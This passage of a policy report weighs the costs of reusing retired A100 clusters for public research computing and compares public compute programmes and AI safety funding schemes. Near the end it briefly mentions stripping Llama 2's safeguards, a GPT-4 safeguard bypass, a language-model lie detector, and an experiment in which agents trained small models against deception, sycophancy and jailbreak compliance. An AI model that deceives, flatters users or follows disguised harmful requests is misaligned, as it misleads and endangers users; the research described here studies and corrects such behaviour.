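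Those conditions are hard to copy. PRObE had a donor nearby, a regular supply of similar machines and a sponsor willing to pay for power. Its founders also knew years ahead which machines were coming. *A New Community Resource for Experiments at Scale* (Gibson, Grider and colleagues, 2010) lists a cluster tentatively planned for each autumn from 2011 to 2013.

Some of the hardware went on to a third use. In 2017 the University of New Mexico was due to receive a retired Los Alamos system through the programme. Delker (2017) reports in *LANL donation adding to UNM supercomputing power* that the system was nine times as powerful as the combined four machines it replaced. The university still planned to add memory and storage.

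### Loans from Texas

TACC, which supplied Ranger and Stampede to the African project, also lends retired hardware directly to universities and other organisations. Applicants send a short email describing their institution, intended use and machine room, and agree to pay for shipping. TACC's *Legacy Computing Program* warns recipients that after some initial advice "you are on your own", because TACC's staff are paid to run the replacement systems. The hardware usually has no warranty, and recipients typically have to find their own storage, software licences, power cables and external network connections.

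This costs TACC very little and suits experienced recipients. Many have been individual researchers or departments that took a single rack, which an existing small machine room can often power and cool. Larger loans can be awkward even for wealthy organisations. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas borrowed 20 racks of Stampede but lacked the space for them and had to house them with a partner.

The African project supplied training, storage servers and site visits, but most of its early sites still failed. An AI programme that applied the Texas model to colleges without computing staff would probably do worse.

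### What is different about AI clusters

AI hardware concentrates far more power in each rack. Core 4 Solutions, the seller of the big A100 cluster on eBay, also advertises a liquid-cooled set of 240 A100s in three racks, with a fourth rack for the cooling equipment. At up to 400 watts per GPU, the 80 GPUs in each rack can draw 32 kilowatts, not counting the processors and network cards. Many university server rooms can't supply half of that to one rack, and few have the pipes for liquid cooling. Newer machines need even more power, with a rack of 72 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs drawing around 130 kilowatts. Even TACC has put its new supercomputer, Horizon, in a commercial data centre built for dense racks, as TACC's *NSF LCCF Horizon Supercomputer To Power Breakthroughs for the Nation’s Leading Scientists* (2025) describes.

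These racks are also harder to divide. Ranger was easy to split up because it used standard components. A custom machine can need its manufacturer's help, and a manager at a US government computing centre told Route Fifty in 2015 that reinstalling a retired Cray supercomputer could cost up to $400,000. A100 clusters fall in between. Most of their GPUs sit in groups of four or eight on a shared board, so a steward can distribute complete servers but can't easily distribute individual GPUs. A German dealer's advertisement, resale.info's *Servidores NVIDIA A100 40 GB GPUs* (2026), warns buyers that its 16 modules are not ordinary plug-in cards and need suitable mainboards. In the 72-GPU Blackwell racks, power, cooling and the fast links between GPUs are built into the rack, so a server removed from it is of little use. When companies retire these racks, the smallest practical donation may be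 a whole rack, which most universities cannot power.

Software support can end while the hardware still works. In 2025 NVIDIA released version 13 of CUDA, the software most AI programs use to run on its GPUs, and dropped support for the V100, a chip launched in 2017. Owners can keep using older versions of CUDA, but new AI tools will gradually stop working with those versions. If the A100, launched in 2020, also gets eight years, its support will end in about 2028. Servers and network cards also need updates to their firmware, the built-in software that controls a device, and some manufacturers provide these updates only to customers with a support contract.

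Second-hand GPUs often come without a manufacturer's warranty. IntuitionLabs found no authoritative public figure for how long a GPU lasts, and it advises buyers to check warranty terms and records of how long the hardware has run. A recipient without a warranty needs spare machines or a repair contract.

The previous owner's data is a smaller problem if someone plans for it. Drives keep their contents when the power goes off, unlike a GPU's working memory, and servers and switches may hold passwords. Some owners grind up the drives to be safe. If the drives are encrypted, the owner can instead destroy the encryption key and leave the drives in place, so the recipient doesn't have to buy new ones.

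### When reuse pays

A simple rule brings these costs together. Reuse pays when

(V + F + R) / (H × s) < P

Here V is the resale value forgone, F is the cost of refitting the hardware for its new site, and R is the cost of running it. H is the number of hours researchers use it, s is its speed relative to a newer GPU, and P is the price of an hour on that newer GPU.

Running costs alone can determine whether old hardware is worth using, as they probably did for Cheyenne. Jacobson estimates that replacing a four-year-old system can double performance while using half to two-thirds as much power, so the same work takes a quarter to a third of the electricity. Even a machine that is already installed eventually stops being worth running. In February 2026, a German university computing centre switched off a nine-year-old cluster because failures and low speed had made it uneconomical, according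 to NHR@FAU's *RIP Meggie* (2026).

The table applies the rule to one A100 that joins a cluster of 400 for three years. The resale value is based on the eBay listing's asking price, rounded to $60 million.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Resale value forgone | $60 million / 9,600, including a share of the server | $6,250 |
| Spares | One-fifth of the purchase price, as at PRObE | $1,250 |
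| Moving and installation | Transport, cabling, drives and shared storage | $1,250 |
| Electricity | 0.8 kilowatts with a share of the server, plus 40 per cent for cooling, at PRObE's price | $3,360 |
| Staff | Two engineers for the cluster, at $150,000 each a year | $2,250 |
| Space, network and repairs | $250 a year | $750 |
| Total | | $15,110 |

Three years contain 26,280 hours. Suppose that occupancy, the share of capacity that users reserve, is 70 per cent, which leaves 18,396 usable hours, and that the chip is worth nothing at the end of the three years.

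The H100 is the stricter comparison, although it isn't the newest chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 as the price in actual transactions in October, well below the median advertised price of $3.53. A B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). By NVIDIA's published speeds, it does about 2.3 times the work of an H100, so an H100-hour's worth of work on it costs $4.14. Standard Mobile Company says an H100 trains models two to three times as fast as an A100, and the middle of that range makes s equal to 0.4. The cost of an H100-hour's worth of work on the reused A100 is then:

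$15,110 / (18,396 × 0.4) ≈ $2.05

That is a quarter less than $2.74, so reuse beats renting under these assumptions. The margin is not large, and several realistic changes would remove it:

- If occupancy falls below about 52 per cent, renting is cheaper.
- If only 6 in 15 machines ever work, as in the African project's second phase, each working GPU has to cover the purchase and refit of two and a half. The cost rises to $3.84, even if the failed machines use no electricity.
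- If a department takes only one server with eight GPUs and needs a quarter of an engineer's time to run it, the cost is $3.66.
- If H100 rents return to their level of November 2025, roughly $1.95, reuse loses unless the price of used A100s falls too.

The marketplace in Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware* shows an indicative price of $9,490 for an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. At that higher resale value, and with spares priced to match, the cost would be $2.58, still just below the rent.

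Reuse compares less well with buying new GPUs than with renting them. Stoa lists a B200 at $43,860. With $5,000 added for its share of a server, 2.5 kilowatts of power including cooling, and the same installation, staff and space costs as before, a B200 used for three years at the same occupancy would do the work of an H100-hour for about $1.43, or 30 per cent less than the reused A100. But a university may not be able to buy one at that price. Rented out at $9.52 an hour, a B200 would earn back $43,860 in little more than six months, which suggests that the purchase price and the rent come from different markets. HardverFokusz.hu gives $6.5 million as a high price for a GB300 rack, or about $90,000 for each of its 72 GPUs. If those GPUs are about as fast as B200s, the same work costs $2.41 and reuse is cheaper. Reuse becomes the cheaper option when new GPUs cost more than around $75,000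 each, server included.

Premise 3 therefore holds when the alternative is renting in late 2026, for a well-run centre that takes hundreds of GPUs and keeps them busy. When the alternative is buying new hardware, whether it holds depends on a price that a steward would have to get from suppliers. The rule also assumes that only the total amount of work matters, but a teacher with 40 students may prefer 40 old GPUs to seven fast ones, and PRObE's users needed hundreds of machines, however slow.

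### Moving the machines, giving time or selling

An owner who wants to help researchers can send them the machines, keep running the machines and give away time on them, or sell the machines and spend the money on compute for the researchers. The next table gives the cost of an H100-hour's worth of work by each route, under the assumptions above.

| Route | Cost | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Move the A100s | $2.05 | Needs a suitable building, staff and months of work |
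| Give hours that no customer wants | $0.32 | Paid jobs can interrupt the research |
| Give hours that a customer would rent | $2.74 | The owner loses the rent |
| Sell the A100s and rent H100s | $2.74 | Access ends when the money does |
| Sell the A100s and buy B200s | $1.43 | Needs a low price, prompt delivery, power and staff |

Hours that nobody would rent are by far the cheapest to give away because they cost little more than electricity, about 13 cents per A100 hour. They may also be rare. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029. If an A100 rents for 40 per cent of the price of an H100, in line with its relative speed, then giving away a rentable hour costs the owner as much as buying researchers the same work elsewhere, so the owner might as well give them cash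 and let them choose.

Time on a running machine is available sooner than transferred hardware. Moving hardware can take a year, as it did with Yellowstone. If the delay cut the A100's useful life from three years to two, the cost of moving it would rise from $2.05 to $2.65, almost the price of renting an H100.

Selling the machines helps researchers only if the owner can spend the proceeds on compute. A company can, but the proceeds of a federal auction usually go to the Treasury. If buyers won't pay the $6,250 asking price, a sale raises less money, so the owner gives up less by moving the machines instead.

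The best form of support also depends on the recipient's size. A national or university centre with trained staff and a few hundred kilowatts of spare power could reasonably take a complete A100 cluster. A small college would do better with time on that centre's machines, because one donated server could cost it more per hour of work than renting an H100.

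## Stewardship: the public bodies that could hold and run the hardware

The steward of repurposed hardware, the body that holds the machines and is accountable for them, will usually belong to a public compute programme. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, loosely defines public compute as government-funded initiatives that give particular groups access to computing. This definition depends on public funding, regardless of who owns the machines, so a ministry provides public compute whether it rents chips from Amazon for its universities or builds a supercomputer.

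Common Wealth, a British think tank, argues that the public should own AI itself and so decide how it develops. Ownership also matters for a donated cluster, because the owner can sell the machines, move them or switch them off.

### Four models of public compute

| Model | Who owns the machines | Who operates them | Who pays | Who decides who gets time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned machines | The state, or a public body it funds | A national laboratory or university | Taxpayers | The funding agency or the centre |
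| Bought cloud time | Companies | The same companies | Taxpayers, sometimes with a share from users | A government office, which approves users |
| Federation | Each provider keeps its own | Each provider | The providers, while public money pays for coordination | A shared office, within limits the providers set |
| Commons | The members, through a trust, cooperative or similar body | Staff who answer to the members | The members, in money, equipment or work | The members |

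State ownership is the oldest model. The US Department of Energy's laboratories have run supercomputers for decades, for work ranging from climate modelling to nuclear weapons simulation. They already have the power, cooling and engineers that a donated cluster needs.

A programme that only buys cloud time cannot house donated GPUs, but it can start quickly. Moving the Yellowstone supercomputer to Stanford took about a year. By contrast, Britain offered small companies up to £400,000 of cloud credits per project in July 2026, and successful companies were due to start in August. Applications opened on 17 July and closed a week later, according to the *Cloud access call* (2026).

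A federation suits second-hand machines because new providers can join with whatever hardware they have, but making different machines work together is difficult. Davies and Vipra found that both China and India struggled with this, and that nobody had yet tried decentralised provision on a national scale with very large investments. China's federation includes data centres owned by city governments and platforms for exchanging equipment, an unusual example of public bodies organising the redistribution of hardware.

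*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a commons as a pooled resource that a defined community runs under its own rules. The idea comes from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how farmers and fishers manage shared water, pasture and fish stocks. Some of their arrangements have lasted for centuries without privatisation or state control. Ostrom identified eight principles that the lasting arrangements tend to share. For example, members contribute in some proportion to what they take, and most people affected by a rule can help change it.

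Garrido-Merchán considers compute the hardest part of AI to hold in common, because an owner can easily measure it and refuse it to others. But easy measurement also helps a commons once it exists. A cluster's scheduling software records every GPU-hour, while a fisher can hide part of a catch. The nearest working examples are modest joint clusters on some campuses, where research groups buy servers, have priority on their own and use one another's idle time. There appears to be no national pool of GPUs that its users govern.

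### The US National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a federation of public and private computing providers. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched its pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and private partners, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI. Researchers and teachers apply through one website for time on public supercomputers, cloud credits, commercial models and datasets. Davies and Vipra put the pilot's funding at $30 million from the government and $80 million from the private sector, much of it in kind. By that count, companies supplied almost three-quarters of the nominal value, but a cloud credit can cost a company much less than its face value.

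The pilot reached more than 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), a call for bids to run the programme's next phase. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the number at about 900 after two and a half years. That is about 22 a month at first and about 40 a month in the following year. In September 2026 NSF gave a slightly different figure of over 800 research projects.

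Summit, one of the first machines in the NAIRR pilot, was a 2018 supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 V100 GPUs. The Department of Energy had planned to shut it down at the end of 2023 but kept it running for most of another year and offered some of its computing time through NAIRR. This is a useful precedent for putting old GPUs into a national programme, although Summit stayed where it was and the department kept paying for its power and staff.

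The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. In September NSF announced a longer-term arrangement: a five-year, $35 million award for a NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, working with TACC in Texas. The operations centre will coordinate the providers, build a new website, train and support users, and gradually take over work from the pilot's teams.

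Under NSF's call for bids, the $35 million cannot pay for buying or operating the hardware on which researchers run their projects, or for competitions to choose and fund new computing resources. The centre may run supporting equipment, such as servers for its website.

A budget of $7 million a year is small even for coordination. The federal task force that designed NAIRR estimated in 2023 that its operating body would need $55 million to $65 million a year and the whole programme would cost $2.6 billion over six years. If the centre could spend its entire award renting H100s at October's price of $2.74 an hour, it would get about 290 for the five years.

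The centre therefore can't use this award to take in and run donated machines. Its two host universities could accept the equipment themselves, but somebody else would have to pay for the electricity and engineers. The cluster could then join NAIRR. NSF defines a resource provider as a private or federally funded organisation that operates or maintains infrastructure for the programme, and the definition doesn't require the infrastructure to be new.

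A Department of Energy laboratory could keep forfeited machines and offer NAIRR's users time on them, as Oak Ridge did with Summit. NSF's planned State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs may be more suitable for private gifts. The hubs will bring together universities, governments, companies and philanthropies to expand regional access to computing, so a hub might find both a building and a sponsor for the machines.

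NAIRR's users have little formal power. The centre must set up a forum whose members elect their own chair and board, but the forum's job is to share good practice and give feedback. Garrido-Merchán calls NAIRR a "state-anchored quasi-commons" because administrators, not users, set the rules on eligibility and allocation.

### Programmes in Britain, the European Union and India

| | AI Research Resource (UK) | AI Factories (EU) | IndiaAI Mission (India) |
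|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The host universities appear to own the machines | EuroHPC, a joint European body, owns the largest machines and shares others with national partners | Private providers |
| Funding | Central government | EU and member states, typically half each | Central government subsidises part of the price, and users pay the rest |
| Capacity | 5,448 GPUs in the largest machine, with others at Cambridge | About 24,000 GPUs in the largest machine, with others across Europe | About 38,000 GPUs on offer from private providers in late 2025 |

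Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with two machines and £250 million. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, which contain GPUs of the H100's generation. Dawn in Cambridge has about 1,000 Intel GPUs. In January 2026 the government promised £36 million for new AMD chips that would make the Cambridge site six times as powerful, according to *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026), published by DSIT, then the science ministry. UKRI, the national research funding agency, now offers time on the third machine that resulted, Zenith.

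UKRI's entry-level award happens to match the imaginary college's 10,000 GPU-hours. Researchers must use the hours within three months, which means keeping between four and five GPUs busy day and night. With that deadline and no money for staff in the award, the college would probably lose most of the hours.

The government plans to expand AIRR to twenty times its 2025 size by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion, but British plans have been unreliable. Davies and Vipra describe a supercomputer project, costing about £900 million, that the government paused. Salmon reports a long argument between the present government and its predecessor over whether anyone had ever allocated the money. A project in Edinburgh, with up to £750 million in funding, has since replaced the paused one. A steward that relies on one ministry can lose its budget when the government changes.

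It is unclear how much of the country's need AIRR meets. Salmon reports Technopolis's estimate that national programmes supply about 15 per cent of Britain's demand for advanced computing. Even at the low end of Technopolis's range for total demand, 15 per cent would be about 5 billion H100-hours a year, but Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million. The 15 per cent therefore can't be a share of those hours, though it may be a share of survey answers.

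The EU's AI Factories grew out of EuroHPC, which the EU and its member states set up in 2018 to buy supercomputers jointly. A 2024 change in the law let EuroHPC offer its machines for AI training and buy new ones designed for it. By October 2025 it had selected 19 AI Factories, which offer access to a supercomputer, along with training and technical help. The most powerful machine is JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 of the same GH200 chips as Isambard-AI. EuroHPC paid half of its €500 million cost, and German governments paid the rest.

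EuroHPC divides both costs and control. Davies and Vipra report that it reserves half of the computing time for researchers across the EU, while member states decide how to use the rest. This division makes it harder for one government to cancel a machine, but more parties must agree to any change.

EuroHPC could also become a source of used GPUs. Leonardo, its machine in Bologna, has nearly 14,000 A100s, more than the eBay cluster. Once a large machine has served for several years, the law lets EuroHPC transfer it to its host, sell it or scrap it. A public body could therefore plan Leonardo's second use before the machine is retired, which nobody managed to do for Cheyenne.

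India mostly buys access to machines owned by others. Under the IndiaAI Mission, approved users choose a chip or cloud service and apply for a subsidy. Davies and Vipra report that these users are usually researchers, non-profit groups or government bodies. In late 2025 the subsidised price averaged 65 rupees an hour, or about 70 US cents. The government pays up to 40 per cent of the full price, so the full price would be a little over a dollar. These are averages across chips of very different speeds, so neither figure can be taken as the price of an H100.

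With the subsidy, the government does not have to guess which chips researchers will want. But a donated cluster could enter such a programme only through a private provider. If the provider received the machines free and charged the state the normal price for time on them, it would keep the value of the gift.

### Why governments pay for research computing

The economic argument for public provision starts with benefits that a researcher cannot sell. Let c be the cost of a project, b the benefit that its sponsor can keep and B the benefit to everybody. A company will pay for the project only if b is greater than c. Society gains whenever B is greater than c. Private money will therefore miss every worthwhile project for which

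b < c < B

Suppose a test of a widely used AI model needs $200,000 of computing and would save 10,000 businesses $100 each, or $1 million in total. Once the result is public, any business can read it without paying, so the tester may not recover the $200,000. Davies and Vipra give AI safety and public-sector applications as examples of areas that companies may neglect for such reasons. They add that researchers who can't get compute at a university leave for industry, which weakens independent checks on companies' products.

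The argument supports paying for the research, but the state could do that with grants and let researchers rent their own chips. One further reason for the state to own machines is security of supply. H100 rents rose by almost 60 per cent in the year to November 2026, so a fixed cloud budget bought over a third fewer hours at the end of that year than at the start. Some research also needs control of the machine itself. PRObE's users, for example, deliberately broke parts of the machine they were using.

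The British government has tried to measure the return. London Economics, the consultancy that evaluated AIRR, estimated that the country's public spending on AI compute as a whole returns six pounds for every pound spent. Salmon reports that around two-fifths of AIRR's users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. Both findings are encouraging, but users who receive free computing have a reason to praise it, and some would have found another way to do the work. The estimated return shows the value of owning the hardware only if spending the same sum on cloud credits would have achieved less.

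### Vendors, ageing and vouchers

Critics object that public compute hands taxpayers' money to companies that already dominate the market. Davies and Vipra share much of this concern. A government that insists on hardware made specifically for AI has fewer sellers to choose from and less bargaining power. Vouchers can have the same effect, and some of the experts they interviewed thought governments sometimes end up subsidising deals between large domestic AI developers and large foreign chip suppliers.

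Repurposing largely avoids this problem, because NVIDIA earns nothing directly when a university takes over used A100s, though the university will still depend on NVIDIA's software. Private users could also capture the benefit later by training a model on free public machines and keeping it secret. Davies and Vipra suggest that stewards might require users to publish their findings and share trained models, while still allowing commercial products.

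Public machines also become outdated quickly, and governments are slow to buy them. Some people now think Britain chose the wrong hardware for ARCHER2, a national supercomputer built entirely from ordinary processors, because it is poorly suited to AI. In the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. A lower rank doesn't make a machine slower, and many researchers need only a few GPUs. A steward of repurposed hardware risks less money but also has less time, because NVIDIA may stop supporting the A100 in about 2028.

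Whether vouchers would be cheaper depends mainly on how busy the machines would be. Under the previous section's assumptions, buying a B200 for $43,860 is cheaper for a university than renting one if occupancy is above about 37 per cent. At the higher price of about $90,000 per GPU, the threshold is 62 per cent. A national centre with a queue can exceed either threshold. Vouchers are better for a lecturer who needs 20 GPUs for two weeks each spring, and for a government that wants to see how much demand there is before it builds anything.

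Users also need more than cheap computing time. Davies and Vipra found that many lack the skills to use large machines and need help with software, networking and data. Users given a voucher for computing time alone have to find that help themselves, so a fair comparison would include the cost of support in both options.

### 5,000 used GPUs and no operating budget

Suppose a company retires 5,000 A100s, in 625 servers, and offers them free to any public body that will take them. The company includes spare parts but no money to run the machines. The table uses the previous section's costs for a three-year life, but assumes that ten engineers can look after the whole cluster.

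| Cost | Amount over three years |
|---|---|
| Moving and installation | $6.25 million |
| Electricity for 5.6 megawatts, including cooling | $16.8 million |
| Ten engineers | $4.5 million |
| Space, network and repairs | $3.75 million |
| Total | $31.3 million |

The gift would cost its recipient almost as much in three years as the NAIRR Operations Center has for five. It would still be good value. At 70 per cent occupancy and two-fifths of an H100's speed, the cluster would supply the equivalent of 36.8 million H100-hours:

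$31.3 million / 36.8 million ≈ $0.85 per H100-hour

Renting the same amount of computing would cost about $101 million. The cluster would be cheaper than renting even if users reserved only 22 per cent of its time.

The NAIRR Operations Center could not accept the cluster, for the reasons already given, and neither could a programme that only buys cloud time. Britain's AIRR has money for expansion, and the cluster would add the equivalent of more than a third of Isambard-AI's computing power, but it would need a site. DSIT's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection* (2026) shows that in July the government was still looking for a site for another AIRR supercomputer. The cluster's old chips would compete with new ones for the same power supply.

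A commons could raise the money from its members. If 50 universities joined, each would pay about $209,000 a year for an average of 100 GPUs. A research-intensive university could afford that but a small college could not, so a public funder would need to pay for some of the memberships. One member would have to own the machines and employ the engineers, at least until the group had its own legal body.

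The most suitable recipient is a national laboratory or large university centre that already has about six megawatts of spare power. In the United States, it could offer time through NAIRR, so it wouldn't have to build its own application system. If no single site has enough power, a dozen universities could take about 400 GPUs each. With two engineers at every site, the cost would rise to about $1.02 per H100-hour, still well below the rental price.

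The steward should agree the following terms before any lorry is loaded:

1. A named funder commits $6.25 million for the move and about $8.4 million a year for three years. If nobody has signed by an agreed date, the steward declines the gift.
2. The donor proves that no lender has a claim on the machines, supplies their repair records and lets the steward test a sample.
3. The donor gives up any say over who uses the cluster. The steward's own procedures decide that, and it publishes the results.
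4. The donor pays in advance for disposal.
5. The steward may sell servers and spend the proceeds on running the others.
6. The steward switches the cluster off once it can rent the same work for less than the running cost, which is about 68 cents per H100-hour.

The right to sell some of the GPUs could solve the budget problem by itself. At the eBay listing's asking price of about $6,250 per GPU, selling half of the cluster's 5,000 GPUs would bring in $15.6 million, roughly the cost of running the other half for three years. Researchers would be better off with 2,500 working GPUs than with 5,000 in storage. The actual sale price would probably be lower, because few buyers want 2,500 old GPUs at once. A government donor might also forbid resale, but a company that wants its gift to be used could easily allow it.

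## Eligible uses: safety research, general science and teaching

A steward with working machines and a budget to run them must decide which uses are eligible, meaning the purposes for which it will accept applications. Uses are classified by the work rather than by who does it, so a chemistry professor's drug-screening project is general science, while the same professor's machine-learning course is teaching.

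### What each use needs

| Use | Typical work | Main need | Suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Repeated experiments on models with public parameters, and occasionally a very large run | Memory to hold the model and short waits between experiments | Older GPUs for small models, newer linked ones for large models |
| General science | Long, varied jobs such as simulation, data analysis and training specialised models | Storage, and software that saves progress | Older GPUs for most projects, newer ones for the largest |
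| Teaching | Many small sessions at fixed hours | A guaranteed start time | Any GPU that current software still supports |

Researchers already use older GPUs for much general science. In 2026 a US Department of Energy computing centre offered research teams up to 10,000 node-hours each on its Perlmutter supercomputer (Griffin, 2026, *DOE Opens Free Supercomputer Access for AI Research Teams*). Each node has four A100 GPUs, so the largest award is 40,000 GPU-hours.

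British awards can be much bigger. The UK government's *AI open access call* let projects request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, for use over 6 or 12 months. The largest award would run 160 of its GPUs continuously for a year. The smallest would equal about 14 A100s running for a year, assuming an A100 does two-fifths as much work as one of Isambard-AI's newer chips.

The UK government also keeps the right to pause these projects when an urgent national need arises. A simulation that saves its progress can resume a week later, but a class that cannot log in at its scheduled time loses the lesson. Teaching therefore needs a stronger guarantee of access than research, even though it uses far fewer computing hours.

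Safety research varies most in scale. One team removed most of the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 model with a budget of a few hundred dollars, while a study of how dangerous behaviour emerges during training may need a whole cluster for weeks.

### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit organisation, runs a free cluster exclusively for safety research. It started with 256 A100s and a user support team. CAIS reports that by the end of 2024 about 350 researchers had used the cluster and produced 109 papers, 77 of them that year. Even if all 256 GPUs had run continuously in 2024, they would have provided only about 29,000 GPU-hours per paper, roughly three times the imaginary college's award.

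The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Policies* restrict users to projects that its staff have approved in advance. A principal investigator, usually a professor, proposes the project and can add four collaborators, or more with permission. Approved teams have no cap on GPUs or hours. Review points come every four months, after major conference deadlines, and a team's access lasts until one of the next two. Teams must report progress to keep access, and staff consider what a team has produced before extending it.

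The technical rules favour many medium-sized experiments over one huge training run. Jobs stop after 48 hours unless staff approve more time, and the scheduling software gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs. Trainees and other early-career researchers typically get "limited access", which confines them to certain nodes.

Projects on the CAIS cluster must focus on the safety of machine learning. CAIS particularly welcomes work on transparency and on language models' resistance to attack. It excludes research that improves general capabilities, such as reasoning on typical problems, including research that makes a model safer only by making it more capable. For example, a project to improve a model's reasoning would not qualify, even though the model might then give less dangerous medical advice. Anyone who uses the cluster for other work faces temporary or permanent suspension.

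In practice, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) interprets safety research broadly. The projects it lists include a way to bypass GPT-4's safeguards, a lie detector for language models and a method of detecting Android malware. The malware project uses machine learning to protect phones, which is useful but isn't obviously research into making machine learning safe. CAIS accepts other topics if applicants can justify their effect on safety, so eligibility depends a good deal on its staff's judgement.

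The cluster still seems to be running, but it is smaller and harder to join. By December 2025, the documentation for the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster* listed 80 A100s in ten servers in Oracle's cloud. The organisation had limited new outside applications to researchers with safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. In July 2026, its online *Getting Started* guide still explained how a principal investigator could request access, although this is weak evidence of how busy the machines are.

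Because these GPUs sit in a commercial cloud, CAIS may have nowhere to put a donated cluster. But it has years of experience judging safety projects, which a national laboratory with spare power might lack. The laboratory could run the machines and ask CAIS, or a similar group, to review the applications.

### A government scheme and a company scheme

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, leads *The Alignment Project*, a fund for research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. The project offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million, along with cloud computing, credits for querying commercial models and advice from the institute's staff. At the launch in July 2025, the UK government announced up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon.

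The first round awarded about £27 million to some 60 projects in eight countries, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports more than 800 applications, so about one in thirteen succeeded. The government promised a second round for summer 2026. By August, the UK AI Security Institute had closed applications and thought a similar programme unlikely that year.

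Anthropic's awards are much smaller but more regular. According to *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, the company offers safety researchers $1,000 in credits to query its public models and reviews applications on the first Monday of each month. It receives thousands of applications a month and doesn't explain refusals. The credits don't cover unreleased models or fine-tuning. Researchers who try to break a model's safeguards aren't exempt from the usage policy, so the experiment could put their accounts at risk.

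Anthropic also runs a four-month fellowship in which people work on safety with its researchers. For the groups starting in May and July 2026, it offered each fellow about $15,000 a month for computing and other research expenses. A fellow who spent all of it on computing could rent about 22,000 H100-hours over the four months at October's price of $2.74 an hour. Over 80 per cent of earlier fellows produced papers, but the company had selected them and given them mentors, so the money alone doesn't explain their success.

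The government scheme can support a whole research team, but it never opens a second round, so researchers can't plan around it. The company scheme opens every month, but Anthropic chooses the topics and has an interest in what outsiders find out about its models. A public cluster would help most with work that falls between the two: experiments that need a model's parameters, cost more than $1,000 and don't justify a large grant.

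A funder can also pay one laboratory directly. In May 2025 Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* recorded a grant of $2.59 million over three years for Professor Jacob Steinhardt's group to buy compute. At October's price, that would run about 36 H100s continuously for the three years. This arrangement needs no steward, but it benefits only people connected with that laboratory.

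### Just Compute

*Just Compute*, a proposal posted on a forum for people interested in effective charity, describes a non-profit that would raise billions of dollars, buy the newest chips and give time on them to researchers working on AI safety, ethics, science and other socially useful projects. Donors could earmark money for particular fields. The proposal also argues that buying the chips would keep frontier developers from using them.

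A commenter asked why one organisation should buy chips, run a data centre and assess research when it could give researchers cash. In another reply, someone suggested that owning chips would pay off if AI soon automated valuable research and made GPU-hours much more expensive. The proposal's author conceded that running a data centre was probably "way too much overhead", but argued that a fund specialising in compute would be easier to administer and to explain to donors.

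The case for repurposing has to rest on what researchers do with the chips, because buying them would slow frontier developers only slightly. At about $49,000 for a B200 and its share of a server, a billion dollars would buy some 20,000 of them, with nothing left for buildings or power. Together they would have the computing power of about 47,000 H100s, or 4 per cent of Colossus 2, and manufacturers could make more chips to meet the extra demand. Buying used A100s would slow the frontier even less, because the leading developers have mostly moved on from them.

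### Ten alignment failures and one GPU at a time

An August 2026 experiment gives an idea of what modest hardware can do for safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with harmful requests disguised to get past the model's safeguards.

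Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier results, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 and sent it to a separate program for scoring. For each safety test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

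closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test would therefore have closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests. If a method didn't improve the model's score on every test, its overall score was zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by training for a single test. The scoring program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

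For all ten failures, the agents' best method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

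The study needed little computing time. Training all 1,601 methods for half an hour each would take about 800 GPU-hours on H200s, excluding scoring. The same work would take around 2,000 hours on A100s, about a fifth of the hypothetical college's award. Some methods might need changes to run on an A100, which has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with 141 on an H200.

The agents needed more compute than their experiments did. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in Claude fees, while an H100 for its experiments rented for $2.74 an hour. Those fees pay for GPUs in somebody else's data centre, so an award of GPU-hours would cover less than half the cost of this kind of research. A steward could reduce the fees by powering the agents with a good open model on its own cluster, but this would use more of the cluster's capacity.

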